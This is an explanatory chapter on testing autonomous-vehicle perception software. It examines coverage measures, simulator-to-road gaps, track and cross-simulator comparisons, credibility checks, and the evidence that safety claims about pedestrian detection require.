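Situation coverage depends on the driving system as well as the test suite. In Goyal and colleagues' highway tests, coverage was 63% with Interfuser and 24% with LAV because the two systems drove differently.

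Behaviour coverage measures how many different things the road users did. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, recorded which situations arose between a car and up to five simulated pedestrians, and how varied the pedestrians' actions were. For the van scene, a list of behaviours might include walking steadily, stopping halfway and turning back. A suite in which every pedestrian walks steadily across could cover all 1,296 cells but only one of these three behaviours.

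### Neurons inside the network

In ordinary software, testers count how many statements of a program their tests have run. Neuron coverage transfers this idea to neural networks. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, survey 89 papers on testing of this kind. In the original version from 2017, the formula is

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test / all neurons.

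Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and 700 of them exceed a threshold of 0.5 at some point during the tests. Neuron coverage is then 70%. If only 450 ever exceed 0.75, a tester who chooses that threshold will report 45% for the same tests.

Later measures use longer lists. One divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k equal sections. A section is covered when a test produces an output within it. With 1,000 neurons and k = 100, the list has 100,000 items. A related measure counts outputs outside the training range. "Surprise coverage" calculates how much the network's internal response to a test image differs from its responses to the training images, divides the range of differences into bins, and counts how many bins the tests have filled.

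The main attraction of these measures is that they need no list of street conditions. A network might respond to an umbrella in an unusual way even if nobody thought of umbrellas. But a gap in coverage is hard to act on. If 300 neurons have stayed below the threshold, the tester still does not know whether the suite lacks umbrellas, snow or lorries, or whether those neurons ever do anything useful. The figure also doesn't measure whether the network's answer is correct, since an image in which the software finds the child and one in which it misses her can activate the same neurons.

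### Percentages from recent studies

*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) provides the clearest example of a misleading 100% coverage result. The study used a language model to write test scenarios for CARLA's built-in autopilot and measured coverage over five parameters.

| Parameter | Bins | Bins tested |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 7 | 7 |
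| Speed of the pedestrian or cyclist | 5 | 5 |
| Angle of approach | 8 | 8 |
| Initial distance | 9 | 9 |
| Time of appearance | 6 | 6 |

The average of the five ratios is 1.0, which Chandra Shekar and Arab describe as comprehensive exploration of the parameter space. But the bins form 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 cells, and there were 1,024 runs. Even if every run fell into a different cell, the tests reached only 6.8% of them. Half of the runs involved only vehicles, so at most 3.4% of the cells were tested with a pedestrian or cyclist. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is more informative because it at least measures coverage of combinations.

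The car crashed in 127 of the 1,024 runs. The underlying data may be unreliable. For example, the summary table lists a collision in a scenario where the minimum distance between the car and the pedestrian was 30 m.

Cui and colleagues' tool, WM-Cov, calculates three ratios from the conditions requested, those that occurred and those with valid evidence:

requested to realised = requested bins that occurred / requested bins

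realised to valid = bins with valid evidence / bins that occurred

valid coverage = requested bins with valid evidence / requested bins

In the version of CARLA that Goyal and colleagues used, for example, the weather settings did not affect the lidar. A tester who ran a lidar test of the van scene in all 1,296 cells would therefore actually test only the 432 dry ones, and coverage of the requested cells would be 33%.

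WM-Cov combines the coverage of single features with that of pairs, in proportions the tester chooses. Cui and colleagues used several methods to select 100 events from a pool of 1,219 simulated events, and the highest coverage any selection reached was 0.24. The features include failure type and risk level. A car that never failed would leave the failure bins empty, so a better car may get lower coverage.

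A number can also be mistaken for coverage when it measures something else. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the dangerous encounters that a fleet of autonomous vehicles had already had. They used 90,000 real scenes of 5 to 15 seconds and a list of 68 types of conflict from an American study of human drivers, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. A large model that reads images and text labelled most of the scenes. SCOUT, a much smaller network, then learned to reproduce the labels from data that the car's perception software had already computed. SCOUT averaged 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the large model.

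SCOUT's headline result is an F1 score of 0.80, which combines precision and recall to measure how well its labels agree with the reference labels. It does not measure coverage, which would be the share of the 68 conflict types that appear in the recordings. Labelling errors would affect that share too. SCOUT's average precision is 0.82, so nearly one in five positive labels is wrong. If a rare type has only one positive label, the fleet may never have encountered it. Yildiz and colleagues call the reference labels human, although a largely automated program designed by experts produced them.

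### Does higher coverage find more faults?

There is some evidence that test suites with higher coverage find more failures. Chandra Shekar and Arab compared their language model with two other ways of generating scenarios. Manual work reached a coverage index of 0.68 and found 8 unusual edge cases, fixed templates reached 0.82 and found 12, and the language model reached 1.0 and found 23. The methods rank the same on both measures, but there are only three of them, and they differ in much more than coverage. Tuncali and colleagues also found most of their failures with their initial suite, which was built to cover combinations of parameters, so spreading the tests widely is a sensible way to start.

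Choosing tests for coverage alone looks less promising in Cui and colleagues' data. Besides the 690 simulation artefacts, their pool contained 230 valid failures and 299 other valid dangerous events. The table shows the results of selecting 100 events with each method.

| Selection | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.236 | 15 | 55 |
| Highest coverage | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
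| Highest risk | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov's combined score | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

Valid failures made up 19% of all the events in the pool. Selecting for coverage produced failures at about that rate, which is hardly better than selecting at random. Selecting for risk produced only failures, but they covered a narrow range.

However, the comparison favours the last two methods because the events had already happened. The risk scores could reflect how each run ended, and WM-Cov's score includes a penalty for artefacts. A tester choosing the next simulation has no such information. The table shows that achieving high coverage and finding many failures are different goals, but it does not show which strategy would find more faults in new tests.

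Franco-Vivo's comparison used new tests, in which some pedestrians moved at random and others used a strategy, such as one learned by trial and error. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian got in the car's way while the car could still avoid a collision. With one pedestrian, random movement gave very high situation coverage, but only 19 of 500 tests (3.8%) were interesting, compared with 80 of 500 (16%) for pedestrians that learned by trial and error.

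Part of this contrast arises because the simulation stopped as soon as a test became interesting, which gave the more effective pedestrians less time to produce new situations. Franco-Vivo reports that with five pedestrians, the type that learned by trial and error and another that planned ahead had higher situation coverage than the random types and the simpler strategies. He left out whether the car passed because he was studying the pedestrians, so his results concern useful opportunities for a failure and don't show how many faults each type would have found.

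The evidence for neuron coverage is more disputed. Its supporters assume that tests which activate more of the network are more likely to reveal errors. According to Guo and colleagues, scepticism about the reliability of these measures grew around 2021, and the number of new papers fell slightly that year.

Such a measure can mislead when test sets differ in size. Nine of the surveyed studies added error-causing inputs to a test set and checked whether coverage rose. But adding inputs can never lower neuron coverage in its original form, so a larger set tends to score higher whether or not the new inputs cause errors. Five studies avoided this problem by keeping the size of the test set constant and changing only the share of error-causing inputs.

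The type of error matters too. Many experiments use adversarial examples, which are images that a program has altered until the network gets them wrong. These images are unnatural, so they may activate unusual neurons. If coverage rises along with the number of errors, the alterations may have caused both, and the result is little evidence of how the network would handle a real child in dark clothes. Pham and colleagues found a more basic problem in their test of Apollo, where neuron coverage of the lidar network hardly changed from one scene to the next.

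Defenders of the approach have replied with better measures, on the view that the early ones were too crude but the idea behind them was sound. Guo and colleagues describe a recovery from 2022 onwards, driven by these newer methods. Some count only the neurons that matter most for the network's decisions. Others measure how much a neuron's output varies across the tests, and how it varies together with other neurons, rather than treating the neuron as simply on or off.

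The reply is reasonable but not yet convincing for perception in cars. Guo and colleagues find no consensus on how to evaluate coverage measures, and they list the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Much of the research also concerns small image classifiers. LeNet, an early network for recognising handwritten digits, appears most often, in 50 studies. For now, a developer can use neuron coverage to find unusual images to examine, but should not offer it as evidence of safety.

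### What full coverage leaves open

Coverage counts the tests that were run, whether or not the software passed them. Suppose the tester runs each of the 972 cells above the shortest distance band once, and the software fails in 16 of the 27 that contain the known weakness. The report could truthfully state 100% coverage and a 98% pass rate, even though the pass rate in the weak condition is 41%.

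Full coverage also doesn't mean that the list of parameters is complete. Chandra Shekar and Arab varied light and weather in their simulations and noticed that the car sometimes detected people late when it was dark or raining. Neither light nor weather is among the five parameters of their index, so the index would have been 1.0 even if every run had taken place at noon in dry weather.

A July 2026 recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, over heavy smoke illustrates the same problem on the road. The recall does not show what Zoox had simulated, but smoke would be an easy condition to leave off a list. The weather parameter of the van scene, for instance, has only three values: dry, rain and fog. All the percentages calculated for that scene would be the same whether or not the car coped with smoke. If the tester adds smoke as a fourth value, the grid grows from 1,296 to 1,728 cells, and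 the coverage of a complete suite falls from 100% to 75% without any change in the tests or the car. Such a drop is good news because the list of conditions is now more complete.

Waymo's recall of May 2026, over flooded roads, was different. There the software recognised the hazard, but the car drove on. Adding floods to the list of conditions would not have been enough to expose such a fault. If the pass criterion only asked whether perception had detected the water, the car would have passed, and the flood cell would have counted as covered. It takes a closed-loop test, with a rule that the car must stop or turn back, to register the failure. (Again, nothing in this shows which tests Waymo had run.)

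Finally, coverage does not estimate the remaining risk. Suppose one ordinary cell, an adult on a dry day, accounts for 5% of all encounters, and the software fails in 2% of the scenes in that cell. The cell adds 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 to the pfs. A suite with one test per cell would miss the fault 98% of the time, and the developer would then see full coverage and no failures in that cell.

Coverage can help testers decide when to stop. Cui and colleagues suggest ending a series of tests when recent runs have added almost no coverage and revealed hardly any new types of failure, and the uncertainty about the failure rate has become small. They also require that no important bin is empty and that few runs are artefacts. This combination is better than a fixed target such as 95% coverage. But coverage may also level off because the generator keeps producing the same scenes, as in Schallau and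 colleagues' drives, where a few classes made up most of the traffic. Before stopping, the tester should try a different source of scenarios and see whether coverage starts to rise again.

### Questions to ask of a reported percentage

Suppose a developer reports that a test suite for the van scene has "98% scenario coverage". Four questions show how much this is worth.

| Question | An answer that settles little | An answer that helps |
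|---|---|---|
| 98% of what? | "Scenarios" | 163 of the 166 pairs of values, with the three missing pairs named |
| With which bins? | "Standard bins" | Occlusion in steps of 12.5 points above 50%, where the pilot run showed the steepest fall, fixed before the main run |
| Weighted how? | "An overall score" | Every pair counts equally, with a separate figure for the share of real encounters covered |
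| With what pass rate in each cell? | "Nearly all tests passed" | The number of tests and failures for each combination of light, contrast and posture |

Coverage depends on how the cells are weighted. The combination of a child, low contrast and an unlit night makes up 36 of the 1,296 cells, or 2.8%, but only 0.05% of real encounters. If the suite omits only this combination, coverage is 97.2% when every cell counts equally and 99.95% when each cell is weighted by its frequency on the road. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't tell from either that the missing combination is the one in which the software overlooks most of the children.

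## How far simulated results hold on the road

The 60% miss rate for children in low-contrast clothing on unlit streets at night comes from a simulator, as do the pfs and the coverage figures for the van scene. The software might do better on a real street, because headlights pick out folds and seams in a coat that the simulator doesn't render, or worse, because a real camera produces noisy images in the dark. More runs in the same simulator cannot show which, because they would all have the same inaccuracies.

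### Where the gap comes from

Four parts of a simulated test can differ from the road. The examples in the table refer to the van scene.

| Source of the gap | What may differ | Result it distorts most |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Noise in dark images, the look of fabric, the number of lidar points on the pedestrian | Whether and when the software detects her |
| Vehicle motion | Braking, steering, the delay before the brakes take effect | Whether the car stops in time |
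| Other road users | A real pedestrian may stop or jump back when she notices the car | Whether a late detection leads to a collision |
| The scenario itself | The combination of light, clothing and distance may hardly ever occur | How often the failure matters |

Errors in simulated sensor data affect perception most because perception has no other input. A planner works with a short list of positions and speeds, which a simulator can supply exactly. A camera image contains millions of pixel values, and a neural network may have learned to rely on any regularity in them, such as the grain of a dark image or the blur at the edge of a sleeve. Nobody has a complete list of the details a network uses, so the simulator's developers cannot know which ones to reproduce.

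Simulated tests can overstate or understate how well a network detects people on the road. Simulated images may be cleaner than real ones, which makes detection too easy. They may also look unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, which then misses people it would detect on the road. Simulators may also lack variety. If a simulator has only 20 pedestrian models, each appears about 150 times in 3,000 tests, and the network is never tested on a coat that none of them wears.

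### Simulated cases repeated on a test track

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulation and the road is to repeat simulated tests with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at a test site in California, which they had recreated in simulation from lidar scans and photographs. A car running Apollo 3.5 turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The test program varied when she set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she stood still. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe.

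They then chose seven of the simulated cases and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was a good guide to which tests were worth running in the real world, but the exact shares are uncertain. With five unsafe runs out of eight, the true share of unsafe runs could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths.

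Individual distances matched less well. In one case the closest approach was 5.85 m in the simulator, but 1.94 m in one of the three track runs. In another, five track runs gave distances from 3.4 to 14.4 m. Some of this variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown and GPS errors shifted the car's starting point. Other possible causes are the lower density of simulated lidar points and the different computers on which Apollo ran.

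To remove timing errors, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four of the track runs, five times each, using the timing recorded on the track. They compared the car's paths by their worst deviation, counting one metre as much as one second. Real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on average, and repeated simulations of the same run by 1 to 4. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

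Based on Apollo's logs, planning was the likely cause of four of the six unsafe track runs, prediction of one and perception of one. In the perception case, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, which led to the only collision. That case was also unsafe in simulation, but the study does not report whether the simulated car failed to detect the pedestrian too. A case can be unsafe in simulation and on the track for different reasons, so a tester who wants to confirm a perception weakness should also compare detection times.

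Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

### Separating perception from motion

A track test changes both the sensor data and the vehicle's motion, so it does not show which caused a difference from the simulated results. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, changed them separately. They drove a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor around indoor obstacle courses in four set-ups.

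| Set-up | Car | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated objects added |
| Real test | Real | Real |

The tests covered two driving systems. The first used a neural network trained on real images to turn each camera image directly into driving commands. The second grouped the points from the depth sensor into obstacles and passed these to a planner. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

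| System and course | Full simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard course | 5 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

On an easier course, neither system failed in any set-up, and the depth-sensor system also had no failures in the unfamiliar room.

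Full simulation overestimated performance in some tests and underestimated it in others, even for the same camera network. Given the same throttle commands as the real car, the simulated car travelled 30% farther, and the radius of its left turns was 45% smaller. Using the real car removed nearly all of these motion errors, but the camera network still failed every run on the hard course. Its results matched the real test only once most of the sensor data were real. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore conclude that perception contributed more than motion to the differences in behaviour.

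A further experiment with the depth-sensor system supports this. When the planner received the true positions of the obstacles, the car completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. When the planner relied on the system's own perception, the car failed four of the eight real runs and none of the simulated ones. Perception caused the real failures, and the simulator did not reproduce them. With so few runs, however, a split this uneven would turn up in about one such experiment in 13 even if the real and simulated failure rates were equal.

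The experiment is also weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems. The depth-sensor system found obstacles with a fixed clustering rule, so its failures do not show how a trained detector reacts to artificial images. The camera network was trained, but it combined perception and driving, so nobody could replace its perception alone. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that the car was small, the courses were simple and the images were not fully photorealistic, all of which may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, though to a different degree, with full-size cars and industrial simulators.

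Mixed reality did well partly because most of each image was real. In the van scene, a real car would drive down a real dark street while a computer inserted the child into the camera images. The child and her coat, which the tester needs to get right, would then be artificial. A child-sized dummy in a real coat is a better test for this weakness.

### When two simulators disagree

Developers cannot test thousands of scenarios on a track, but they can run them in a second simulator. If a scenario passes in one simulator and fails in the other, the result depends on something that at least one of them models incorrectly.

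Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran 592 scenarios, each in both a simple and a detailed simulator. Some of the scenarios tested Autoware Mini, a compact relative of the Autoware driving system. For these, the detailed simulator was CARLA, where the software had to find obstacles in simulated lidar data. The simple simulator gave the software the true positions of all obstacles and used a simplified model of the car's motion. The other scenarios tested FrenetiX, a motion planner, in a different pair of simulators.

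The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX scenarios. Nearly all of these matching results were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, or about ten of the 592. When the results differed, usually only the detailed simulator had reported a failure.

An agreement rate can be high even if the simple simulator is useless for finding failures. Suppose that 80 of 100 scenarios pass in both simulators and the other 20 fail only in the detailed one. The agreement is 80%, but the simple simulator has missed every failure. A report should give the four combinations of verdicts separately. The rates also don't describe ordinary driving, because a search produced some of the scenarios.

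Sorokin and colleagues then searched for failures with the same time budget in each simulator and counted only those that the detailed simulator confirmed. The table gives averages over six searches.

| Test | Search in the simple simulator | Search in the detailed simulator | Search using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Autoware Mini, another car cuts in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
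| FrenetiX, lane change | 6 | 16 | 44 |

In the cut-in test, the simple simulator completed about 613 runs per search and the detailed one 320, yet the simple one produced no confirmed failure in any of the six searches. An obvious explanation is that the simple simulator always tells the software where the other car is, so the software cannot detect it late. The simulator's simplified motion could also explain the result, and the experiment does not separate the two. The low agreement for FrenetiX suggests that perception is not the only cause, because FrenetiX only plans the car's path.

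For the searches in the last column, a program predicted from each scenario's parameters whether the two simulators would agree. The search used the simple simulator when the program predicted agreement, and the detailed one otherwise. This saved time but missed some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of the simple simulator's passes in the detailed simulator, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the FrenetiX scenarios failed. The method is useful for finding failures quickly, but its passes are weaker evidence than passes in the detailed simulator.

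A failure confirmed in CARLA, the detailed simulator, has still been shown only in simulation. CARLA advanced in steps of 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 2 m. In the pedestrian test, a run failed if the moving car came within 1 m of the pedestrian, so the step length alone could change the result of a close run.

### Simulated collisions and real ones

Even perfectly simulated sensors would not help if the scenarios were unrealistic. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real ones that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for cars in autonomous mode. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public collection of scenarios produced by a program that searched for situations that made Apollo crash.

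| Share of collisions | Simulated | California |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 49% | 5% |
| In the dark with street lights | 50% | 33% |
| Rear-end collisions | 41% | 63% |
| Collisions with a pedestrian | 10% | 0.4% |

The simulated share for rain largely reflects a choice by DeepScenario's developers, who used sunny and rainy weather about equally often. The California figure is also hard to interpret. In San Francisco, rain fell on about 19% of days in 2023, but only 5% of the reported collisions happened in rain. The cars may have handled rain well, or the companies may have tested less on wet days. Song and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no data on when the companies tested.

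The two sets look much more alike by the second measure, which ignores how often each kind of collision occurs and considers only whether similar ones exist in both sets. Of the 24 distinct combinations of attributes in the simulated set, 17 also occur in the California reports. But there are only five attributes: weather, light, road surface, unusual road conditions and type of collision. Two rear-end collisions on a dry road in daylight count as identical even if a parked van hid the other vehicle in only one of them. Because the comparison leaves out occlusion, clothing and distance, it cannot show whether the scenarios test perception realistically.

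Conditions that appear in the wrong proportions are easier to correct for than missing ones, because a tester can weight the results by the operational profile but cannot weight a condition that the simulator lacks. The simulator behind DeepScenario, for example, did not support snow. Its lead developer also told Song and colleagues that cars could fly into the air after a collision and that the weather changed instantly instead of gradually.

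### Comparing failure rates

Zhao and colleagues propose a check that compares the overall failure rates. The tester runs comparable scenarios on the road and in the simulator, and accepts the simulator if

Pr(|simulated rate − road rate| < ε) > 1 − α.

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the two estimates, and 1 − α is the required confidence. In their invented example, a failure is a near miss, ε is 0.02 and the required confidence is 95%.

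The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 0.034. In the simulator it has 45 in 2,000, a rate of 0.0225. The difference is −0.0115, with a standard error of

√(0.034 × 0.966 / 500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0088.

A normal distribution with this centre and spread has 83% of its area between −0.02 and 0.02. That is less than 95%, so the simulator fails. The table shows this result and two further attempts, all compared with the same 500 road scenarios.

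| Simulator | Runs | Near misses | Rate | Probability that the difference is below 0.02 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 45 | 0.0225 | 83% | Fails |
| Original | 4,000 | 102 | 0.0255 | 91% | Fails |
| Improved | 2,000 | 58 | 0.029 | 95.1% | Passes, narrowly |

Most of the increase in probability after doubling the number of runs comes from the higher rate of near misses in the new runs. If the rate had stayed at 0.0225, the probability would have risen only from 83% to 84%. Even an unlimited number of runs would have raised it only to about 85%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios.

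Zhao and colleagues then run the improved simulator 50,000 times and get 1,415 near misses, a rate of 0.0283 (95% confidence interval 0.0269 to 0.0298). The road estimate of 0.034 lies outside this interval, but the two results don't contradict each other because the road estimate has its own interval, from about 0.018 to 0.050. The narrow interval describes only the simulator. The extra runs reduced the uncertainty about the simulated rate to about 0.0015 either way, while the check had shown agreement with the road only to within 0.02. A developer who quoted the narrow interval as the near-miss rate on the road would overstate how precisely that rate is known.

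The simulated rate was below the road rate in all of these attempts, which is the dangerous direction for an error. Zhao and colleagues note that false alarms in a simulator may be tolerable while missed hazards can be catastrophic, and that their check does not yet distinguish between the two. A tester could allow a smaller difference when the simulated results are more optimistic than the road results.

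The check has a more serious weakness when failures are rare. With the van scene's pfs of 0.0003, there is an 86% chance that 500 road encounters contain no failures. A simulator that gave the software the true position of every pedestrian would probably show no late detections either, so the two rates would match and the simulator would pass. The tolerance of 0.02 is also more than 60 times the pfs. Reducing it to 0.0001 would take about 115,000 road encounters, even with an unbiased simulator and unlimited simulated runs.

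The check is more practical in the weak condition, where failures are common. Suppose the tester repeats the scene with the child on a dark test track, and the software misses the dummy in 64 of 100 runs, compared with 120 of 200 in the simulator. There is then a 97% probability that the true miss rates on the track and in the simulator differ by less than the tolerance of 15 percentage points, and the simulator passes for this condition. At the pace of the California track tests, 100 runs would take about two and a half days if one set-up were enough.

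The tester should also repeat some conditions in which the simulated car passes, such as an adult under street lights, because a simulator can wrongly record failures as passes. Passing this check does not prove that the simulator is accurate in general. Zhao and colleagues would add evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well it was developed.

### What standards and regulators ask

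Two ISO standards from 2022 set the general framework. Under ISO 21448, as Song and colleagues summarise it, developers need to test all relevant scenarios, especially in conditions that challenge the sensors. Zhao and colleagues cite ISO 34502, a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, when they warn that simulated results may not fully capture performance on the road. Neither standard sets a single figure for how closely a simulator must match reality, so the developer has to choose a tolerance and justify it.

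Song and colleagues report that the European Union's rules for approving automated vehicles require manufacturers to test critical scenarios from real driving, as well as others that are reasonably foreseeable, and to evaluate any simulator they use. United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving call this evaluation a credibility assessment and divide it into five properties.

| Property | Question for the van scene |
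|---|---|
| Capability | Which conditions can the simulator reproduce, and does fog affect the lidar as well as the camera? |
| Accuracy | How close are the simulated detection distances to those measured on a track? |
| Correctness | Are the data and the code sound, for example the calculation of how much of the pedestrian the van hides? |
| Usability | Do the people who run the tests have the training and procedures to avoid mistakes? |
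| Fitness for purpose | Is the simulator suitable for this ODD and for the claim it has to support? |

For perception testing, a simulator's most important property is its fitness for the particular use. A simulator can be accurate enough to test braking but not to test whether a lidar detects a child in fog. The developer should therefore seek acceptance of the simulator for a particular use and name the sensors and conditions.

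The UN regulation on automated lane keeping covers only that function, and a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was still a draft at the start of 2026. A developer who plans to submit simulated tests needs to know which text applies in the country of approval.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

The same test results can support much stronger or weaker claims, depending on the developer's other evidence. The figures below are again illustrative.

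The weakest claim is about the simulator alone: "In simulation, version 5.2 of the software misses 60% of children in low-contrast clothing on unlit streets at night, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points." To support it, the tester must provide the results of the 200 runs, the pass criterion and a description of how the remaining details of each scene were sampled. The tester must also show that the light and clothing settings changed the sensor data and that the child was in view, but doesn't need road data. The claim is enough to justify retraining the network or booking a test track.

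A stronger claim extends the result to the real car: "Version 5.2 has the same weakness on a test track, where its miss rate is within 15 percentage points of the simulated rate." This claim covers only the tested condition, and supporting it requires the 100 track runs, with the same software and the production car's sensors. The dummy's coat must reflect light about as a real coat does, and laser pulses too if the car uses lidar. The developer should also compare detection distances in the simulated and track runs, to check that the simulator didn't produce a similar miss rate for a different reason.

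The strongest claim is about traffic: "On the streets in the ODD, the software detects a pedestrian behind a van too late in fewer than 1 in 500 encounters." Suppose 3,000 nominal tests have produced no failure, which limits the simulated pfs to 0.001 with 95% confidence. The developer also needs to know what share r of the real failures the simulator reproduces. Since the simulated pfs is at least r times the real one,

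real pfs < 0.001 / r.

To estimate r, the developer recreates 50 misses from road recordings in the simulator. If the software misses the pedestrian again in 35 of them, r is about 0.7, and at least 0.57 with 95% confidence. The real pfs is then below 0.001/0.57, or about 0.0018. Because either bound may be wrong, confidence in this result is only 90%.

The calculation also assumes that the 50 misses are typical of all real ones. People or a separate sensor, not the perception software, must therefore have labelled the recordings. The operational profile must come from the same streets and seasons, and the software version must not change. After deployment, the developer must keep comparing the simulated rate with new road data. If the simulator gives the software the true positions of all pedestrians, r is zero for missed detections, and no number of simulated passes can support the claim.
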